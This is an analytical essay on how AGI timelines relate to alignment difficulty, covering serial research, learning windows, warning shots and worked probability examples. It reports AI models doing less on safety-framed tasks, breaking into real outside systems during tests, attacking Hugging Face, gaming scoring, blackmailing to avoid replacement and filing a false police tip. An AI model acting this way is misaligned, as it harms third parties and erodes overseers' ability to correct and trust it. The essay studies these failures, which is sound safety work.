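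OpenAI then tested Astra on pairs of coding tasks. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the code in each pair was technically identical. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

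OpenAI's simplest explanation for the behavior was excessive caution, and it does not appear to have been a plan to obstruct safety research. When the company removed every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points. The lost time was easy to recover once the researchers knew the model was at fault. If they hadn't known, they might have concluded that their method didn't work and counted the model's reluctance as evidence that alignment is hard.

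### When lost years act like a harder problem

If all alignment work could be done in parallel, hiring more researchers could make up for an earlier AGI date, but hiring can't recover years lost from serial work, which has to be done in sequence. If the serial work takes between 5 and 50 years, the chance of finishing it before AGI falls from 60% to 30% when AGI is 10 years away instead of 20. The chance falls by the same amount if AGI is still 20 years away but the serial work takes twice as long. The more of the work is serial, the more an earlier date resembles a harder problem, because extra effort can't compensate for either.

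AI labor can break this connection by changing how much research fits into a year. Suppose that at today's pace AGI needs ten more years of research, and alignment needs eight. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, AGI arrives in two and a half years and the alignment work takes two. The timeline is much shorter, but the alignment researchers still finish first. If AGI research is four times as fast but alignment research is only two and a half times as fast, the alignment work takes 3.2 years and finishes about eight months too late. Those two speedups have the same ratio as in OpenAI's test, although OpenAI measured how much of each task the model completed, not how quickly it worked.

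Alignment research and AGI development could also speed up by different amounts because the work itself differs. One of Soares's readers asked whether building AGI also requires a long series of steps that must be done in order. If it doesn't, a sudden abundance of AI researchers would speed up AGI development more than alignment. If developers have to wait for long training runs while safety researchers can learn from small experiments, AI labor could speed up safety research more. A forecaster who hears that AGI will arrive five years earlier therefore needs to know why. If AI is speeding up research in general, safety researchers may recover some of the lost time. If companies have moved people from safety research to building more capable models, safety research has five fewer years and fewer people.

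## How many failures can people learn from before one is fatal?

Extra years are useful partly because they give researchers time to try an idea, see it fail and try another, which is how most sciences advance. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that alignment doesn't allow this where it matters most. He thought people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He guessed that they could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work.

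Yudkowsky thinks the danger lies in the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Developers can make thousands of mistakes with weaker systems beforehand and learn from all of them. But if their method fails on the critical try, nobody survives to correct it. Yudkowsky counts the deadline and the lack of retries as separate problems. He thinks humanity would be in danger even if it had unlimited safe retries before a deadline, or unlimited time but only one try.

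*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the lethality of mistakes as a bigger obstacle to aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) than the lack of time. It argues that even three hundred years of theory would probably lead to a wrong consensus if nobody could watch an AI become radically smarter a few times. Scholars agreed that the Sun goes around the Earth until Galileo's telescope revealed moons going around Jupiter, but people would discover that their theory of superintelligence was wrong only through the catastrophe it caused.

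Galileo's case also supports a more hopeful conclusion. Jupiter and its moons were a small system that he could see from outside, and they were similar enough to the solar system to refute the idea that everything in the sky circles the Earth, though they didn't prove that the Earth goes around the Sun. Experiments on weak AI systems might be useful in the same limited way, by exposing a bad theory of alignment before anyone relies on it.

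### Does more time make the critical try safer?

How much extra years help depends on what researchers can learn in them. If researchers have a 67% chance of finding, before the deadline, a method that passes every test on weaker systems, and such a method has a 60% chance of working on a dangerous system, their overall chance of success is about 40%. Unlimited time would raise it to 60% but no further, because none of the tests can reveal the remaining failures. To do better, researchers need tests that more closely resemble the real case, and extra time helps with that only if it brings better instruments or more instructive models.

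A commenter quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used to think that slowing down was pointless, because pausing for a year at GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commenter changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents now speed up the best alignment researchers, and thinks another six months might decide the outcome. Bostrom's advice to pause late rests on a similar idea. GPT-2 also couldn't work alone for 30 hours, so researchers couldn't have used it to study how a model behaves when it does.

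There may also be more than one critical try. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to reach a dangerous level of capability within two years of the first. If each of the six has an independent 90% chance of getting alignment right, the chance that all six do is 53%. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, since later developers could copy a method that had worked, if they were willing to use it.

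### What can weaker systems teach?

People who worry less about the critical try expect it to resemble earlier ones. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last and fails in similar ways, developers can study the failures while they are still survivable.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives this view some support. Between July 30 and September 9, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic eventually found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they kept pursuing their task even when this could do harm. The company had already described milder forms of both faults. In an earlier business test, for example, one model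 justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic concluded that the break-ins were more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of failure.

Researchers can also create a failure on purpose to study it. In July, one of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then built a simplified simulation of the attack, so it could test other models without endangering anyone. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. That version attacked in 38% of runs, which suggests that rewarding this habit in training makes such attacks more likely.

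But seeing the milder failures didn't prepare Anthropic for the severe ones. Its tests before release gave no warning, partly because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since simulated that combination. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

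The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results mean for the real world. Researchers make a test safe by making it different from the critical try, and a more perceptive model is more likely to notice the difference. Xerxes, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind whom thezvi quotes, says people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

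Yudkowsky expects that some problems won't appear in weak systems at all. For example, a model that would replace its overseers if it could succeed may give no sign of this until it can. Researchers might bring such problems out early, as Anthropic did with its altered model. To rely on this, they would have to foresee every lethal problem, reproduce it in the right form and find a fix that still works on stronger systems. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that recklessness appears in mild forms first, but much weaker evidence about failures that require abilities no model has yet.

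### Three intervals

The number of rounds of iteration that developers get is the learning window divided by the repair time. The learning window is the period when systems are similar enough to the dangerous ones for people to learn from them, but too weak to destroy humanity. The repair time runs from a failure to a tested fix. The lead time, which is the time until dangerous systems arrive, is not part of this calculation.

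Suppose dangerous systems are six years away and instructive ones are four years away. The learning window is 24 months, so if each repair takes four months, developers get six rounds of learning from failure. Then a forecaster learns that dangerous systems are only three years away. If instructive systems are now one year away, the window is still 24 months, so developers lose three years of serial research but still get six rounds.

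| | Learning window | Repair time | Complete rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time of six years | 24 months | 4 months | 6 |
| Lead time of three years, same window | 24 months | 4 months | 6 |
| Lead time and window both halved | 12 months | 4 months | 3 |
| Lead time, window and repair time all halved | 12 months | 2 months | 6 |

If each round has a 30% chance of producing a method that would work on the critical try, the chance of finding one is 88% over six rounds and 66% over three. A forecaster who lowers the estimate from 88% to 66% because the lead time has halved is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the window has halved too.

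Sometimes that assumption is reasonable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to give about 2030 as his median date for an AI that could take over AI research, but he moved it to 2027 in November 2026, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the group's new forecasts more than any other single factor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

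Faster progress shortens the learning window as well as the lead time, because models pass through the instructive range more quickly. At double the speed, a 24-month window lasts 12 months. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AI is causing it, the window may keep shrinking. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each faster generation leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

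Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher, gives an extreme version of this forecast. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Hammond argues that human limitations used to leave months between model releases, which gave researchers time to probe a new model, design better tests and develop new alignment methods. Once AI research is fully automated, Hammond expects that improvements that recently took three to six months will arrive at least every 24 hours. If that happened, people could not complete even one round of this work between models, and AI would have to make any repairs as well.

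### What a slow repair costs

METR's best-known measurements give a sense of how much changes while developers work on a fix. A model's "time horizon" is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

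At this rate, time horizons more than double during a four-month repair. By the time a fix is ready, the model that failed may be several generations old. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If developers had found a failure at the start of July and taken four months to fix it, they would have trained all three models before the fix was ready. They would then have to test whether it worked on the new models.

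The doubling time also gives a rough idea of how long the learning window lasts. Suppose people can learn from a model once its time horizon is a tenth of that of the first dangerous system. At the present rate, models cover that tenfold range in 12 months, which allows three four-month rounds. METR (2026) put the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. At that slower rate, the range would take 23 months, or nearly six rounds. The right factor is unknown, and if models become instructive at a hundredth of the dangerous level, the window at the present rate is 24 months.

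The doubling time is one of the more reliable numbers here. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error in the horizons matters little for this calculation, which uses only the rate of growth.

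A more serious objection is that success on METR's tasks exaggerates progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. In those records, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

Progress at OpenAI was still fast at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in March 2026 agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 35% of tasks twice that long. The length of task they could do at a given low success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Even if real capability grows at only half the rate METR measures, it increases by almost half during a four-month repair.

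Developers can keep the same number of rounds if AI speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up everything else. Coding fixes may well get faster, but people also have to work out what to test, and models are worse at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Anthropic had needed this kind of work before its break-ins, because nobody there had thought of the test that would have revealed the problem.

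### When does a warning shot reduce the risk?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change what people do. It reduces the risk only if people notice it, understand what went wrong and change their behavior before the next system makes the same mistake at a larger scale. Forecasters sometimes expect warning shots to make the world safer more or less automatically, but in 2026 people had trouble with every one of these steps.

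Anthropic found its first three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. At OpenAI, models in training had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months. OpenAI found out only after the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi.

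Outsiders noticed some incidents sooner. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. But outsiders who see the result of a failure don't always recognize it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

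Delays like these add to the repair time. If developers need two months to notice a failure and four more to fix it, a 24-month learning window has room for four rounds instead of six. If they need seven months to notice, as Anthropic did with the January break-in, it has room for two. Better monitoring could therefore help as much as a long postponement of dangerous systems, and it doesn't require competitors to agree.

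Understanding the incidents took longer still. On July 30 Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. It inferred that the models had attacked real targets by mistake, because their written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation and classified the behavior as misalignment.

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

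How developers explain the failure affects how they fix it. If the only problem was a setup error, disconnecting the tests from the internet would be enough. If the model disregards evidence in order to finish a task, the same fault could cause harm elsewhere, and developers have to change how they train it. Some outside readers took the disclosure less seriously than Anthropic did. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrases the disclosure as a boast about having broken into more companies than OpenAI had.

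### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic changed its procedures fairly quickly. It improved its monitoring, isolated its test environments better, set stricter conditions for outside partners and added tests for the behaviors it had missed. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. In October the company reported that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, ten weeks after the first disclosure.

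The newer models' better behavior in simulations is harder to credit to the warning. Anthropic could already test both models by early September, when it had only just finished reinterpreting the incidents. It thinks earlier changes to the models' training explain most of the improvement, but it never found a single root cause. Developers who don't know why a problem shrank can't be confident it will stay small in the next model.

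The OpenAI figures show that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September through hiring and transfers, with much faster growth after the Hugging Face attack. This is the clearest sign that a warning shot increased the amount of alignment research. But over the same eight months, a 3.6-month doubling time would multiply time horizons by nearly five. Nobody knows how much additional safety work each doubling requires, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's safety work grew fast enough to keep up.

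The political response began in late July, about a week after news of the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. This probably made it easier for people with very different risk estimates to sign.

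OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An early count, using LinkedIn figures for company size, found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it played down the danger. He asked how security measures or stronger oversight would help against a superintelligence that was improving itself. His objection raises the problem of the critical try again, since practice at containing weak systems may not help with a strong one.

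It is unclear how much of this response the attack caused. The signatories' stated concern was automated research, which would have worried many of them without the attack. But the attack made the concern easier to explain. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, cited it as a reason people building AI were worried about the pace, and said "we don't have full control over our AI systems".

Development continued throughout. In August Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta honor earlier promises to stop if they could not make their systems safe. thezvi reports that OpenAI was deliberately slowing some of its work and had locked down its new Astra model, but was not interested in an extended pause and still intended to release Astra soon. Amodei later called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported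 the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. METR's assessment found that in October Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic delayed a training run at the end of November, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Some people nevertheless find the year's events encouraging. They had feared that AI would go from harmless to lethal in one jump, without warning. Instead, several serious incidents killed nobody but got the attention of companies and governments. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more hopeful that people would choose a cautious path, largely because of the July letter. Another forecaster became more optimistic for a similar reason, but still gives only a 30% chance that people could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over.

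Others mainly see poor control. Companies that expect to build superintelligence had accidentally connected dangerous tests to the internet and failed to notice the consequences for months. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, worries that new models will increase the possible damage every couple of weeks while efforts to reduce it fall behind. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, concluded that nobody at a leading company should now be doing research to make AI more capable. He argued that if even one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop.

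The optimists mostly talk about the learning window, and the pessimists about the repair time. The events of 2026 should make people less worried if they had expected no visible failures before the fatal one, but more worried if they had assumed that a leading company would notice within days that its model had broken into another company, and would understand why.

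## When is news of shorter timelines also evidence about how hard alignment is?

Students who hear that tomorrow's exam will last one hour instead of the usual three will expect to finish fewer problems. But they might also guess that the problems are easier, because teachers tend to match an exam's length to its contents. That guess would be a mistake if the exam were short only because the school needed the hall for a concert.

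An earlier date for AGI by definition makes alignment harder relative to the time available. It also causes researchers to have done less of the required work when AGI arrives. Neither link is evidence about how much work alignment requires.

An early arrival date for AGI is evidence about how much work alignment requires only if one fact about AI affects both. With such a common cause, an early date may be evidence that alignment is easier.

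Trying a new model sometimes gives people evidence about both timelines and alignment difficulty. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction, and wondered how this should affect their p(doom). The capability is a reason to expect AGI sooner, and the friendliness is a reason to think this kind of AI is easier to align. Both may have the same source, since the model learned much of its skill and friendly behavior from human writing.

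### Why a later date may be safer

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note they describe as rough, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They think it quite likely that the risk of AI taking control from humanity is lower if this happens on the later dates.

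Two of their reasons are causal. With more time, more people and money would go into reducing the risk, and society would know more. If AGI arrived in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity would have another eight or 18 years to advance. They note that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, eight extra years would make it two to six times as large.

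Their other reason is that takeoff would probably be slower. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take longer to arrive and will also improve more slowly afterward. The timing of AGI and the speed of takeoff also both depend on how AI speeds up its own development, whether by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Improving software is the fastest of these and probably the easiest to automate, so an early takeoff would probably rely on better software, while a later one might have to wait for new factories.

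*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which this link is strong. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI would take about 10^36 basic calculations using 2020 algorithms. If the median were 10^31 instead, Davidson would expect a significantly faster takeoff, with about a 40% chance that AI goes from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year, and a 70% chance that it takes under three years.

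A faster takeoff mainly shortens the learning window, and doesn't necessarily mean that alignment requires more work. Forethought expects developers to use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and help align stronger ones, and these methods work less well if capabilities jump. So a forecaster who hears that AGI will come early because AI is easy to improve should expect a shorter learning window as well as a shorter lead time.

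Taylor and MacAskill give no figures for takeover risk by date. In their appendix, they estimate how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Taylor's estimates are 0.21 if AI research is automated by 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. These estimates account for dangers such as a handful of people seizing power, a catastrophic war, or society settling on bad values too early. They matter for deciding which scenarios to work on, but they can't be used as takeover risks. Taylor and MacAskill also warn that they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

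### Is the current kind of AI unusually safe?

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that the current approach to building AI may be unusually safe. Language models start by learning to predict human text, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value that later training can build on. It would probably be much harder to teach human goals to a system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games like StarCraft. AGI will probably come from language models if it arrives soon, but developers may be using something else if it takes decades.

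In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years earlier, so the core technology could change as much again by 2035. He also thinks the people who warn about AI risk may have lost influence by then if the transformation they expected hasn't happened. So if transformative AI arrives later, less safety work might be done before it than simple growth rates suggest.

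Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, makes a much stronger case that later AI could be harder to align. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually replace them with "brain-like AGI", which would learn more like a human brain. He guesses this is probably 5 to 25 years away. He thinks this AGI would make alignment abruptly harder and would need so little computing power that tens of thousands of people around the world might be able to build it.

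*Foom & Doom 2* argues that brain-like AGI would be harder to align than a language model because it wouldn't imitate people. A language model trained to predict the next word will produce that word in a similar situation, so it copies human behavior without needing a motive. People who are kind in ordinary writing are usually not preparing a betrayal, so a model that copies them usually won't be either. A brain-like AGI would observe people without copying them, much as someone can watch water run over a cliff without wanting to jump. Its goals would come from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

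Programmers would have to write a reward that makes the system care about people for their own sake, and nobody knows how. Systems trained on a reward can satisfy it without doing what the programmers intended. For example, one program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose.

Current models also use reinforcement learning, but Byrnes thinks it mostly selects among behaviors they have already learned by imitation. In a partly invented example, a model that starts with random settings has a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing a difficult proof. Learning to imitate text raises this to 1 in 1,000, and later training raises it to 30%. The later training makes the model far more useful, but it multiplies the chance of success by only 300, while imitation multiplies it by 10^47.

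Byrnes worries that this balance is changing. If developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks by any means, it may become more competent but also more ruthless. A language model that became superintelligent through a lot of this training might no longer have the safety advantage of today's models. Early AGI would then be weaker evidence that alignment is easy, even if it did come from language models.

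Researchers can test part of this without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, grew nervous in 2025 as the use of reinforcement learning increased. Several models trained heavily with it lied, cheated on tests or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. But *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes rapid improvement over the following months. Anthropic used one AI to tempt models into misbehaving and another to judge the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) did much better than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 (November) did better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated behavior such as blackmail.

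These results suggest that, at least in 2025, developers could make models more competent without the downside Byrnes fears. Leike cautions that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He was writing before Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise describes models becoming better aligned as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

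Other people expect the current paradigm to be the dangerous one. When asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares replied that building it soon with anything like modern methods would be "a death sentence", given how little anyone understands about AI. On this view, AGI might be easier to align if it arrived later because people had first found a method they understood.

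### An example with two paradigms

The effect of an early date depends on which side of this argument is right. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that language models will lead to AGI. If they do, there is an 80% chance that it arrives early. If they don't, somebody has to invent another kind of AI, and the chance of early arrival is only 20%. The forecaster finds Byrnes's argument fairly persuasive, so they give a 40% chance that alignment is hard in the absolute sense if AGI comes from language models, and a 70% chance if it comes from something else.

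At the start, the chance that alignment is hard is 55%, the average of 40% and 70%. The forecaster then learns that AGI will arrive early. This is four times as likely if language models lead to AGI, so the chance that they do rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that alignment is hard becomes

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%.

The forecaster now thinks alignment is probably easier than it seemed, but there is less time to do it. Suppose the chances of failure are as follows.

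| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 90% | 60% |
| Alignment is easy | 40% | 10% |

Before the news, the total risk was 52.5%. After it, the risk is

0.46 × 90% + 0.54 × 40% = 63%.

The forecaster is right to expect alignment to take less work and still consider a bad outcome more likely. The loss of time alone would have raised the risk by 15 points, to 67.5%, but the evidence that alignment is easier lowers it by 4.5 points, to 63%.

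A forecaster who agrees with Soares might swap the two estimates, giving a 70% chance that alignment is hard with language models and a 40% chance that it is hard with something else. The same news then raises the chance that alignment is hard from 55% to 64%, and the total risk to 72%.

| Which kind of AI is harder to align? | Chance alignment is hard, after the news | Total risk, after the news |
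|---|---|---|
| Something other than language models | 46% | 63% |
| No difference | 55% | 67.5% |
| Language models | 64% | 72% |

All three forecasters started with a 55% chance that alignment is hard and put the risk at 52.5%. They believed the same news about the date and agreed about how damaging lost time is. They disagreed about what an early date implies about the kind of AI people will build.

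In this example, early arrival is bad news overall or at best neutral, whatever the forecaster believes about the paradigms. Even if language models were certain to be easy to align and everything else were certain to be hard, the evidence would only just cancel the effect of the lost time, leaving the risk at 50%. This result depends on early arrival adding 30 points to the chance of failure in both rows of the table. If it added less than nine points, the forecaster who trusts language models should find the news reassuring.

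The evidence is also weaker for people who are already confident about where AGI will come from. Byrnes thinks more than 95% of people working on AI safety see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. If the first forecaster had started 95% sure that language models would lead to AGI, news of early arrival would have lowered their probability that alignment is hard only from 41.5% to 40.4%.

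Someone who already knows which paradigm will produce AGI should not change their estimate of alignment difficulty when timelines shorten. In this example, the date is evidence only about the paradigm, so if AGI is certain to come from language models, the chance that alignment is hard is 40% whether AGI arrives early or late. If somebody instead makes brain-like AGI work within five years, AGI will arrive early and that chance will be 70%. The total risk is then 75%, compared with 60% for an equally early AGI built from language models. News about timelines usually comes with an explanation, such as better benchmark scores or a new kind of algorithm, and the explanation may be better evidence about difficulty than the date.

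### Does early arrival leave less unused computing power?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. They expected coordination to be easier if AGI came soon. Takeoff would probably also be slower, they thought, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", or computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

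Suppose a company needs half of all the suitable chips in the world to build the first AGI. Even if it obtained the rest, it could only double the computing power behind the system. If it needed 1% of them, it could in principle increase the computing power a hundredfold using existing chips. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so the later AGI arrives, the smaller the share it is likely to need.

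This seems to contradict Forethought, which expects a slower takeoff if AGI comes later, but the two arguments depend on different explanations for when AGI arrives. If AGI comes early because it needs surprisingly little computing power, there will be a large overhang and takeoff may be fast, as in Davidson's model. If it comes early because companies spent heavily and used nearly every chip they could get, there will be little spare computing power. So "AGI by 2028" could be evidence for either a fast or a slow takeoff.

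The distinction also matters for revised forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than expected. Faster progress is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it isn't the same as discovering that AGI needs only a hundred-thousandth of the computing power Davidson had assumed.

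*Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 reply to Altman, accepts part of the overhang argument. The poster thought that speeding up AI in 2015 might have slowed the eventual takeoff, giving people more time with powerful systems, but still favored slowing progress in 2023, because language models were already good enough for useful safety experiments and much research must happen in sequence. A commenter added that the overhang argument supports faster progress only when it comes from greater spending. Better algorithms also bring AGI sooner, but they can increase the overhang by letting developers do more with each chip.

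Critics also think OpenAI has undermined its own argument. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects to Altman's efforts to expand the supply of chips, and whoever posted it later pointed to OpenAI's 2025 computing deals, worth up to $1.5 trillion. The deals increase the computing power that would be available to an AGI that needed only a small share of it, though they may not leave much idle if developers use new chips as soon as they get them. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could be enough to train human-level AI, the overhang is already enormous, and building AGI a few years sooner would do little to reduce it.

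None of this is direct evidence about the required work. It concerns the length of the learning window, which a forecaster should count separately.

### Learning a date and changing it

Altman's argument is also about changing when AGI arrives, whereas the forecaster in the two-paradigm example only learned the date. A patient whose fever has gone down has reason to think the infection is clearing, but the lower temperature is much weaker evidence of that if they took a pill to reduce it. Similarly, a delay in AGI is evidence about AI if it happened because AGI was difficult to build. If governments postponed AGI, the delay is mainly evidence about governments.

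Kokotajlo ran into this problem in a discussion started by elifland, where people estimated the risk for different AGI arrival dates. Kokotajlo would have put the risk below 50% if he had shared the later timelines of researchers such as Ajeya Cotra, but he expected AGI much sooner. To estimate the risk if AGI arrived in 2042, he therefore had to consider why it had taken that long. Cotra might have been right, but the delay might also have come from a "weird" history, such as one where an alarming accident leads to a successful 15-year ban, until North Korea builds AGI anyway. He thought such a world would be more dangerous than Cotra's, because AI would be cheaper to build, the overhang would be larger and takeoff would be faster.

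Suppose two people agree that AGI in 2042 would carry a 40% risk after an ordinary history and an 80% risk after a ban that collapses. The first has always expected AGI around then, and thinks 90% of the ways to reach 2042 are ordinary. Their estimate for that year is 44%. The second expected AGI before 2030 and thinks half of the ways to reach 2042 involve such a ban, so their estimate is 60%. They agree about how dangerous each history is but disagree about the risk in 2042, because they have different timelines. (Kokotajlo said he was very unsure of his own estimate for late arrival.)

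For the same reason, risk estimates for different dates don't directly show the benefit of a delay. In the first version of the two-paradigm example, the risk is 63% if the forecaster learns that AGI will arrive early and 42% if they learn that it will arrive late. These figures don't by themselves show that postponing AGI would lower the risk by 21 points.

But learning that AGI will be late also makes it more likely that language models failed, which raises the chance that alignment is hard to 64%. Postponing AGI wouldn't make language models fail. If the forecaster knows that AGI is on course to arrive early and governments then postpone it, the chance that alignment is hard stays at 46%, and the risk falls to

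0.46 × 60% + 0.54 × 10% = 33%.

The delay therefore lowers the risk by 30 points, which is more than the minister estimated. With the swapped estimates, the minister would overestimate the benefit. The risk is 72% on learning that AGI will be early and 33% on learning that it will be late, so a delay appears to lower it by 39 points. A deliberate delay would lower it only from 72% to 42%, which is again 30 points.

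This assumes that the delay affects nothing else, but it might. Byrnes fears that campaigns against language models will encourage researchers who are trying to replace those models and can present their own work as safer. If the delay led half of the developers who would have succeeded with language models to use another kind of AI, the chance that alignment is hard would rise from 46% to 58%, and the risk after the delay would be 39% instead of 33%. That would still be much lower than 63%, and Byrnes would rather have AGI later because so much alignment work remains.

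How people organize a delay also affects how useful the added years are. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, whose six authors include Kokotajlo, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow AI research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *How to pace the US frontier*, covers what the United States could do first and uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a chosen capability level.

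In this proposal, 2040 is a target, not a forecast, so it isn't evidence that AI is hard to build or that language models have failed. The proposal is meant to give the world time to prepare. By contrast, in the scenario that worried Kokotajlo, which is dated only two years apart from the proposal's target, a ban collapses and a country outside it builds AGI. A planned delay could still end the same way if some country refused to take part, or if chips piled up while developers waited.

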